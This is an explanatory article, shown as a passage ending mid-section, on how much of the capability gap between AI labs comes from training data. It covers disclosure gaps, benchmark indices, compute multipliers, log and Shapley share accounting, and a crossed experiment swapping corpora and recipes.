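# How much of the capability gap between AI labs comes from training data

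## What counts as training data, and why its share is hard to see

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text to write, answer questions, produce code and carry out tasks. A few companies, usually called AI labs, compete to build the best ones. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The capability gap between two labs is the difference in measured ability between their best models on a given date.

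Three inputs go into a model. Compute is the arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the model's design and training procedure. Data is the material the model learns from. A lab can lead because it uses more compute or has better algorithms or better data, and most leads probably combine the three. Data's share of a lead is hard to measure, partly because people use the word "data" for several things and partly because the leading labs say almost nothing about their own.

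### How a lab makes a model

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The lab collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Researchers call the average error on text that the model has not seen its pretraining loss. As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

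A pretrained model can continue a document, and post-training teaches it to act as an assistant. The lab fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A task with its own automatic scorer, such as a programming exercise with tests, is called an RL environment.

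The training stages are no longer clearly separate. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 with an extra step between them, called mid-training, which gives more weight to science, mathematics and code so that reinforcement learning starts from a strong base. Microsoft also kept synthetic data, meaning text written by a language model, out of pretraining, while other labs use it freely.

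### Four meanings of "data"

Quantity is the number of tokens, the D in the rule of thumb. Quality is how much a model learns from each token, and labs raise it through data curation, which means extracting clean text from web pages, removing duplicates and filtering out junk. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how public datasets have improved. In 2019 a typical one, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the makers of datasets such as UltraFineWeb were starting from scrapes of the whole web, and could train a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

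Domain mix is the proportion of code, mathematics, web prose and other material in the training data. It differs from quality, since a clean corpus of nineteenth-century novels will do little to improve a model's Python. Which data is better also depends on what the model is for, because at a fixed training budget each added token of code replaces a token of something else.

The last kind of training data is the tasks and expert examples used in post-training, meaning RL environments, worked solutions and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Token counts are a poor measure of their value. A few thousand good physics problems may contain less text than an afternoon's web crawl, but they take experts a great deal of time to write and give the model practice at one particular skill.

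Labs group many kinds of material together as training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists in a single box prose in many languages, software code, mathematical data, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. Someone who says a lab has "better data" could mean any of these.

### Why outsiders cannot look up the answer

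The leading labs do not publish the token counts, domain mix and training compute that would let an outsider begin to apportion the gap between two rival models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, five of which covered the training data's size, languages and domains, and whether outsiders could see or replicate it. Companies averaged 15% on those five, the lowest score for any topic. Eight of the 13 scored zero, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only IBM and Writer, neither of them close to the frontier, gave the compute of their final training run, and the models that probably took the most compute were the ones whose makers disclosed least about it. Outsiders cannot get around this with the rule of thumb, because N is missing as well as D. Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation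 Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that earned no points for basic facts such as model size.

Wan and colleagues find plausible motives for companies to withhold information about their data and compute. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to name data sources (Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion), and companies may regard their compute as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned every available point for disclosing the inputs to its model, so disclosure is at least possible for a company that wants it.

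The EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* restates. The Commission has had power to enforce this since August 2026. But the template offers only three size ranges for text, and the largest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that box in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. So did SmolLM3's developers, whose open model has just 3 billion parameters, as Maynard noted in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Providers must state whether they used a kind of source but never how much of it, and nobody audits the answers.

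The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these filings. It reported in August 2026, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. By the start of December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, and gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

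Labs' disclosures about compute are little better. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra came out of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Calculating the total number of operations (FLOP) would also require the length of the run and how busy the chips were. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI is also the only frontier lab to have directly disclosed its compute capacity over time, but it gave that capacity as electrical power for the company's whole fleet.

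### How data dropped out of the accounts

With so little known about individual labs, researchers have mostly studied how the field as a whole improved. The standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a study by the research group Epoch AI with partners at MIT and Northeastern University. It covers more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two old collections of test text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. The question was how much less compute a model needed each year to reach the same loss. The starting point was a known scaling law:

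L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and the remaining letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D by a growth factor for each year, so that a 2023 lab's tokens and parameters each count for more than a 2015 lab's. The result is "effective compute", the compute that the old methods would have needed to perform as well.

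*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference later the same year kept the eight-month estimate but widened the range to 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence. From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from "algorithmic progress", compared with roughly a million-fold growth in physical compute. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they never directly observed a gain as large as 22,000 in their dataset.

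This calculation does not measure data's contribution separately. The token count enters through D, so data quantity is counted as part of compute, and data quality has no variable at all. The equation does not distinguish a dataset of spam from a dataset of textbooks of the same length. If the textbooks produce a lower loss, the improvement is attributed to the calendar year, and the study labels that yearly gain algorithmic. Domain mix barely registers, because a shift towards code would do little for predictions of Wikipedia text and might even hurt them. The study excludes post-training by design. Ho and colleagues listed the quality problem among their limitations, writing that their method could not separate better data from better use of data. But when MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, summarised the work for general readers, it named two drivers of progress,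 compute and algorithmic innovations.

### Millidge's argument that the remainder is mostly data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should track data as a third term, and that a large part of what they call algorithmic progress is progress in data. On Millidge's account, core architectures and training methods stayed essentially the same from 2022 to 2024, while labs scaled up and improved their datasets. The largest exception was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends heavily on having good problems.

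Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Their architectures and training setups are "practically identical", but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Millidge thinks matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions of the kind that benchmarks contain. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores across generations, and concedes that Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

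Forecasters hadn't noticed the contribution of training data because no lab has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data. Without that comparison, observers credit scale with improvements that came from the dataset. Millidge also pointed to the data-labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from the big labs.

The Qwen3 comparison is only suggestive. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better targeted, and training on more tokens takes more compute, so some of the difference comes from scaling. Because the data is "closer to the benchmarks", it is also unclear how much of the gain carries over to work that no benchmark covers. Millidge admitted that the argument rested on experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and proposed a test. It would hold compute fixed, train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe each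 on 2022 data (such as the Pile, a public collection) and on 2025 data, and see which change affects the results more. Millidge expected the data to matter more. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment along these lines, using small models and public datasets.

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, has since written for Epoch AI that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and that most of it may be better data. One reason is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's current best guess of a tenfold software gain per year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Still, some studies that tried to leave out synthetic data and models trained on other models' outputs also found very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that data explains all of it.

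A rival explanation, which doesn't involve data, is that some algorithmic innovations help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. At small scale, the key algorithmic innovations of the period explained less than a tenfold gain. But as Epoch AI reports the results, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat an older type of network by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, such gains come to about 2.2-fold a year, not far short of the threefold in the 2024 study. That extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, and the gains are again measured by loss, where data aimed at particular skills would show up least. Ho expects that both explanations are partly right.

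### Progress over time and a gap between labs

If two labs train with equal compute and both adopt a new data filter that doubles the effective compute of any training run, both models improve but the gap between them stays the same. If only one lab adopts the filter, it gains a twofold lead in effective compute. Millidge could therefore be right that data drove most of the field's progress, even if data explains none of the gap between OpenAI and Meta today. Conversely, the leader's advantage could come from a private dataset even in a field that advanced mainly by buying more chips. The answer also depends on the date of the comparison, because a lab that finds the filter a year before its rivals has a lead from data only until they catch up.

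The 2024 study cannot measure gaps between labs because it represents software only by publication date, and so assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms and data at any one time. Ho has since called that assumption clearly false. The Qwen3 comparison cannot isolate the gap either, because it compares Alibaba in 2025 with Meta in 2023 and so mixes two years of general progress with the differences between the two companies.

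Some kinds of data are more likely than others to create a gap between labs. All the providers whose filings Maynard collected reported using public datasets, and Anthropic names Common Crawl, an open archive of the web that any rival can download. Anthropic also reports using licensed text, private datasets from third parties, conversations from users who agreed to share them, text from physical documents it acquired, and synthetic data from models it has never put on the market. A competitor may have equivalents of these, but it cannot copy them from a public archive. Even the shared sources can end up different, because each lab filters and mixes them in ways it does not disclose.

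## Measuring a gap between labs and dividing it into parts

To estimate how much of a capability gap comes from training data, an analyst needs to measure the whole gap and divide it into parts that add up to the total. The size of the gap depends on the tests, the date, and which models the labs have released. The split depends on the accounting convention, and changing the convention can double data's share.

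### Index scores

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark saturates in one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The method assumes that

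score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how fast the score climbs as capability rises. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, provided that other models link their tests. The method uses neither training compute nor release date. An index with compute built into it would be no help in finding out what compute contributes.

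The live index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long people need for it. GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI scores at 142, got 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

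The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is simpler. It is a weighted average, with weights chosen by the firm. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter. The firm rebuilds the index often. In June 2026, version 4.1 gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but version 5.0.1 leaves that test out. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared.

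Epoch AI holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disagrees, comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the intervals, so going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The objection is strong against claims that progress has sped up or slowed down over many years. It matters less when comparing two rival labs in the same month, because their scores are usually close together, and the value of a point changes little over a short range even if it varies a lot across the whole scale.

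### Lags in months

The other common unit is time. The lag between two labs is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

A lag in months is easier to picture than a gap in points, but it depends on the leader's speed as well as the distance between the labs. A 6-point gap is a lag of six months if the leader gains 12 points a year, but only three months if it gains 24. If the leader speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same.

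Measured lags also change with the timing of model releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was widest at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 other benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The different tests explain some of the contradiction. Lags measured the day before and the day after a big release can also differ by months, even though neither lab's ability to make models has changed.

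### How large the gaps are

Among the leading closed labs, which sell access to their models but keep the parameters private, the gaps are small and the order keeps changing. These are scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 for one leading model from each of five labs:

| Lab | Model | Released | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 | 156–167 |
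| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 | 154–165 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 | 153–164 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 | 151–164 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | April 2026 | 152 | 148–159 |

The four scores from American labs are within about 4 points of each other, and every interval in the table overlaps every other. The 1-point difference between Google and Anthropic is within the noise, so it can't be meaningfully split into shares due to compute, algorithms and data.

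By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with a score of 58, against 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Leads like this tend to be short. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated that it had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Epoch AI's equivalent figures in October 2025 were three months and about 7 points. In December 2026 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

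Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how quickly a gap in points can change. It scored 55 at release, 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and above the best models OpenAI and Google then sold. Six weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Most of the increase presumably came from new closed releases, since Moonshot's model had not got worse.

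Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, has since estimated that Chinese open-weight models are four months behind. The comparison between Chinese and American models overlaps a good deal with the one between open and closed models, because several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs.

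### The gap depends on the domain

A general index averages over skills, so two labs can have the same overall score while one is well ahead at a particular kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags for individual skills. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. Both lags are longer than the four-month general figure, though that figure dates from May.

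Government testers have found a different pattern. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The evaluators agree on the rough size of the cybersecurity lag but not on whether it is larger or smaller than the general lag.

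Labs also have specialisms. The ECI method predicts a model's score on each benchmark, so Ho and colleagues could look for results that differed from the prediction. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. The pattern may also reflect differences in training data, because more compute generally improves a model on all kinds of tasks, while a large share of code in the training data should mainly improve its coding.

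The choice of tests can also hide a gap. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A developer that trains on material resembling the public tests can catch up on them without catching up elsewhere. Epoch AI similarly cautions that open-weight developers may optimise harder for benchmarks, in which case the ECI would understate how far they are behind the closed labs.

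### Models the public has not seen

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and described it as the first public model of Anthropic's Mythos class. METR and Epoch AI had tested an earlier member of that class, Claude Mythos Preview, before its release, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*. The notes also describe an internal version of the ECI at Anthropic, which is built mostly on private benchmarks and has scores that aren't comparable with the public ones.

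If two labs both hold their models back for three months, the public lag between them is unaffected. If the leader waits six months and the follower releases at once, the public lag understates the real one by six months. That may be one reason people inside the leading labs give longer estimates. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei can see models that outside testers can't, but he also runs a company that competes with the Chinese labs.

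### From points to compute multipliers

A gap measured in points or months can't be divided directly among compute, algorithms and data, because those aren't measured in points or months. The usual solution is to express everything as an amount of compute.

If a lab trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots capability against training compute, the points form a rising curve. Improving the recipe, perhaps with a better filter for the training text, lets the lab reach each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the curve left. The size of this shift is the compute multiplier, or how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. For example, a model trained with a filter that has a multiplier of 2 matches a model trained without the filter on twice as much compute. Effective compute is the compute the lab used times its multipliers. Two labs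 can be compared in the same way, using one lab's recipe as the baseline.

An index gap can be turned into a multiplier if the slope of the curve is known. Ho and colleagues fit

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm, k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the recipe. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within one generation of Meta's Llama series, since those share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Across three generations k averaged 0.168. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a distance that the published index sets at 20 points, so one ECI point is about 0.042 units. Tenfold compute is then worth about 9 points.

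By this conversion, the 8-point gap between open and closed models corresponds to about seven times the effective compute. The estimate depends heavily on k, ranging from about 5 times with the steepest of the three Llama slopes to 16 times with the shallowest. The slopes come from models made in 2023 and 2024, and nobody has published enough about the compute behind current models to check whether they still hold.

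### Shares on a logarithmic scale

The factors that make up a gap multiply together, so dividing the gap into shares requires logarithms. In an invented example, lab B's model performs as well as lab A's would with 10 times the compute. B used 4 times as much compute as A, its data is worth a factor of 2, and its algorithms are worth a factor of 1.25, which together give 4 × 2 × 1.25 = 10.

Adding the multipliers gives 7.25, which isn't the gap. Counting only the extra part of each (3 for compute, 1 for data, 0.25 for algorithms) gives 4.25, although the extra part of the whole is 9. Counting in doublings does work. Four times the compute is two doublings, the data is one doubling, and the algorithms are about a third of a doubling:

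| Ingredient | Multiplier | Doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 | 2.00 | 60% |
| Data | 2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Algorithms | 1.25 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Together | 10 | 3.32 | 100% |

An ingredient's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the whole gap, in any base. Adding up doublings makes sense because capability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute in Ho and colleagues' data. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points, wherever it comes from. With the slope k at 0.168, B's lead of about 9 points would consist of 5.5 from compute, 2.8 from data and 0.9 from algorithms. The slope cancels out of the percentages, so an error in k changes the size of the gap in points but not the 60/30/10 percent split. The same arithmetic applies with pretraining loss in place of an index.

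Percentage shares aren't useful when one lab has more compute and the other has better data and algorithms. Epoch AI's dataset lists training compute of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released a month later, and marks both numbers as speculative. GPT-5 scores higher, at 150.0 to 147.4. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had about an eighth of the compute and a lead equivalent to another factor of 1.9 in compute, so its data and algorithms together were worth about 14 times xAI's. As percentages, compute would account for around minus 300% of OpenAI's lead and everything else for around 400%, which is harder to interpret than the multipliers of one-eighth and 14.

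Epoch AI has warned that it isn't clear whether the Grok 4 and GPT-5 comparison reflects a real difference in software. Even if it does, the comparison can't be used to work out how much of the factor of 14 comes from data and how much from algorithms. That requires an estimate of the effect of data alone, and the most direct way to get one is an experiment that changes the training data and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed.

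### Tokens inside the compute figure

The rule of thumb for training compute includes the token count, so doubling a lab's tokens without changing its model's size is counted as a twofold gain from compute and no gain from data.

In the worked example, B's fourfold compute might consist of a model with twice the parameters trained on twice the tokens. Data's share of the gap then depends on how an analyst classifies the extra tokens, even when the arithmetic is correct. Counting them as compute attributes 30% of the gap to data, for its doubled quality, while counting them as data raises that share to 60% by including the doubled quantity.

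Most analysts count a difference in training tokens as a difference in compute, which is sensible for ordinary web text. If A could have downloaded the additional text but didn't have the chips to train on it, then A lacked compute. The convention fails when good text is scarce. A lab may have chips to spare but no more worthwhile Python to train on, so it must repeat its existing text or add worse material. B's additional tokens count as a data advantage only if A could not have obtained tokens of the same quality even with B's chips.

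The choice matters more than it used to, because training tokens account for a growing part of what is counted as compute. *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those a model uses on any given token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in open-weight models. Recent ones train on 20 times more data per parameter than the optimum in the Chinchilla scaling laws, which come from a 2022 study of how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text.

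Compute can also be mistaken for data. When a lab has a large model write training text for a smaller one, estimates of the smaller model's training compute usually leave out the compute behind that text. Epoch AI points out that this makes the smaller model look very efficient.

### Ingredients that depend on each other

The worked example assumes that B's data is worth a factor of 2 regardless of what it is combined with, but in practice ingredients often interact. Epoch AI notes that training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste at the scale of GPT-2 but has become very important at the scale of GPT-5. A set of excellent reasoning problems is therefore worth much more to a lab with plenty of compute than to a lab with little.

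In such cases the shares depend on the order in which the analyst adds the ingredients. In another invented pair of labs, A scores 140, B scores 149, and they differ only in compute and data. Suppose A would score 144 if it had B's compute but kept its own data, and 142 if it had B's data but kept its own compute. Separately, the two changes add 4 points and 2 points, but B leads by 9, and the other 3 points appear only when a lab has both B's compute and B's data.

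An analyst who adds compute first credits compute with 4 points, from 140 to 144, and data with the remaining 5. An analyst who adds data first credits data with 2 points and compute with the remaining 7.

| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to data | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then data | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Data, then compute | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Average of both orders | 5.5 | 3.5 | 39% |

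Nothing about the labs favours one order over the other, so an author who wants data to look important can add it last. The standard remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among members whose contributions depend on who else is present. It is the average of what a member adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. For the two labs, this gives data 3.5 of the 9 points. If the ingredients don't interact, every order gives the same result, and the Shapley value equals the plain logarithmic share. Some researchers who compare labs by regression report Shapley shares to avoid choosing an order.

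The averaging is fair, but it requires a lot of information. With three ingredients, there are six orders and eight combinations of A's and B's inputs. Outsiders have seen two of those combinations, the models that A and B released. Results for the other six, such as A's algorithms and compute with B's data, have to come from experiments or statistical estimates.

A Shapley share also can't be used to predict how much a lab's capability would change if its data changed. Data's share here is 3.5 points, but A would gain 2 points if it acquired B's dataset, and B would lose 5 if it lost that dataset. Forecasting what a lab would gain from better data requires knowing the value of the data in that lab's own situation, which can be far from data's average share of the gap.

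### When better data changes the slope

A compute multiplier is a single number only if the old and new curves of capability against compute are parallel. Epoch AI notes that they may not be, and that better data could change how steeply capability rises with compute. A change of algorithm has had this effect, since the transformer's advantage over an older type of network grew with compute.

Under the formula C = k × ln(F) + b, if B's data raises k to r times A's value, the data's multiplier grows in proportion to F to the power r − 1. If the data makes the curve 10% steeper and has a multiplier of 2 in an experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the multiplier is 6.3. Using 6.3 instead of 2 in the earlier example would raise data's share from 30% to 53%.

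A curve that is 10% shallower has the opposite effect. The same factor of 2 shrinks to about 0.6 at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a lab with that much compute would do better with the old data. This is plausible, because aggressive filtering might well help a small model, which can learn only a little, but hurt a large one that could have learned from the discarded text.

The evidence on real slopes is thin. Ho and colleagues found k to be 0.18 for the first generation of Llama, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so the slope appears to differ between recipes from the same company. But each figure is based on four models, and Ho and colleagues say they don't know why the Llama 3.1 figure is so low. They had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, and they assumed in their estimates that gains don't.

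Text written by another model is an extreme case, because it can have a very large compute multiplier for a lab that is catching up and none for the lab in front. Epoch AI explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, learning from the best existing model's outputs lets a lab reach that model's level with less compute, but doesn't let a lab that already has 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond it.

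## Swapping the training data while holding the recipe fixed

An experimenter can find out what a dataset is worth by training one model on old data and another on new data while keeping the training recipe, meaning everything except the data, the same. A project proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money from donors, would hold constant the architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, the training code, the numerical precision and the evaluation procedure. It would also fix the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters).

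### How the experiment works

1. Pick one recipe and two corpora, for example web text collected in 2019 and web text collected in 2025.
2. Train models on each corpus with several different amounts of compute, which gives two curves of ability against compute.
3. Repeat the runs with a few random seeds. A seed sets the model's starting parameters, and two runs that differ only in their seeds get somewhat different scores.
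4. Give every model the same test.
5. Read off the compute multiplier from the distance between the two curves.

Experimenters have to compare models trained on different data by their scores on tasks rather than by pretraining loss, the usual measure for comparing recipes. Models are best at predicting text that resembles their training text, so loss measured on Wikipedia tends to be lower for the model whose corpus has more encyclopedia articles. Task scores are noisier than loss, however.

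A single swap measures how much the new data helps under one recipe. To learn whether it would help as much under another, the experimenter has to train a model with every pairing of recipe and corpus, which is called a crossed design. Beren Millidge proposed a crossed design in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Anson Ho wanted something similar in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because the best ablations then available had varied only the algorithms.

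### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Jerry Han published a crossed experiment with one open recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, from the non-profit lab Ai2. Over those years developers improved the optimisers, changed how models track each token's position, and rearranged the normalisation steps that keep the numbers inside a network from growing too large. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

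Patel and Han trained with five tiny compute budgets, between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, counted with the 6 × N × D rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla optimum, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, enough for that run without repeating data, so UltraFineWeb's much larger size gave it little or no advantage. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effects of data quality and domain mix.

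To give each recipe and corpus a fair chance, Patel and Han tried different splits of compute between parameters and tokens for each pairing and budget, and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. The only hyperparameter they tuned carefully was the peak learning rate. They swept it at five combinations of model size and tokens per parameter, then fitted a formula to set it everywhere else, except for OLMo-2, because Ai2 had already published settings for models this small. In a later check at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the learning rates were at or near their best values.

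Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Each point on the compute curves came from at least three seeds, and the error bars on the scores are the standard deviation across them. For the multipliers, they used a bootstrap, rerunning the calculation many times on simulated noisy scores and reporting one standard deviation either way. They expect the real uncertainty about the recipes to be larger, since they did limited tuning and small models are sensitive to settings. Poor tuning makes a recipe look worse than it is, and nobody knows whether this affected the older or the newer recipes more.

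### The results

At the 10¹⁹ FLOP budget, six years of improvements in data were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in recipes to a 3.7-fold increase.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier over six years | Multiplier per year | Range for the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

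Patel and Han published the joint gain as a yearly figure, and compounding it over six years gives the 15. With the published range, the result could be anywhere from 11 to 20.

Progress was uneven from year to year. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2, did better at every budget up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but worse at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han suspect noise in OLMES, because NeoX still had the lower loss on unseen text from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages.

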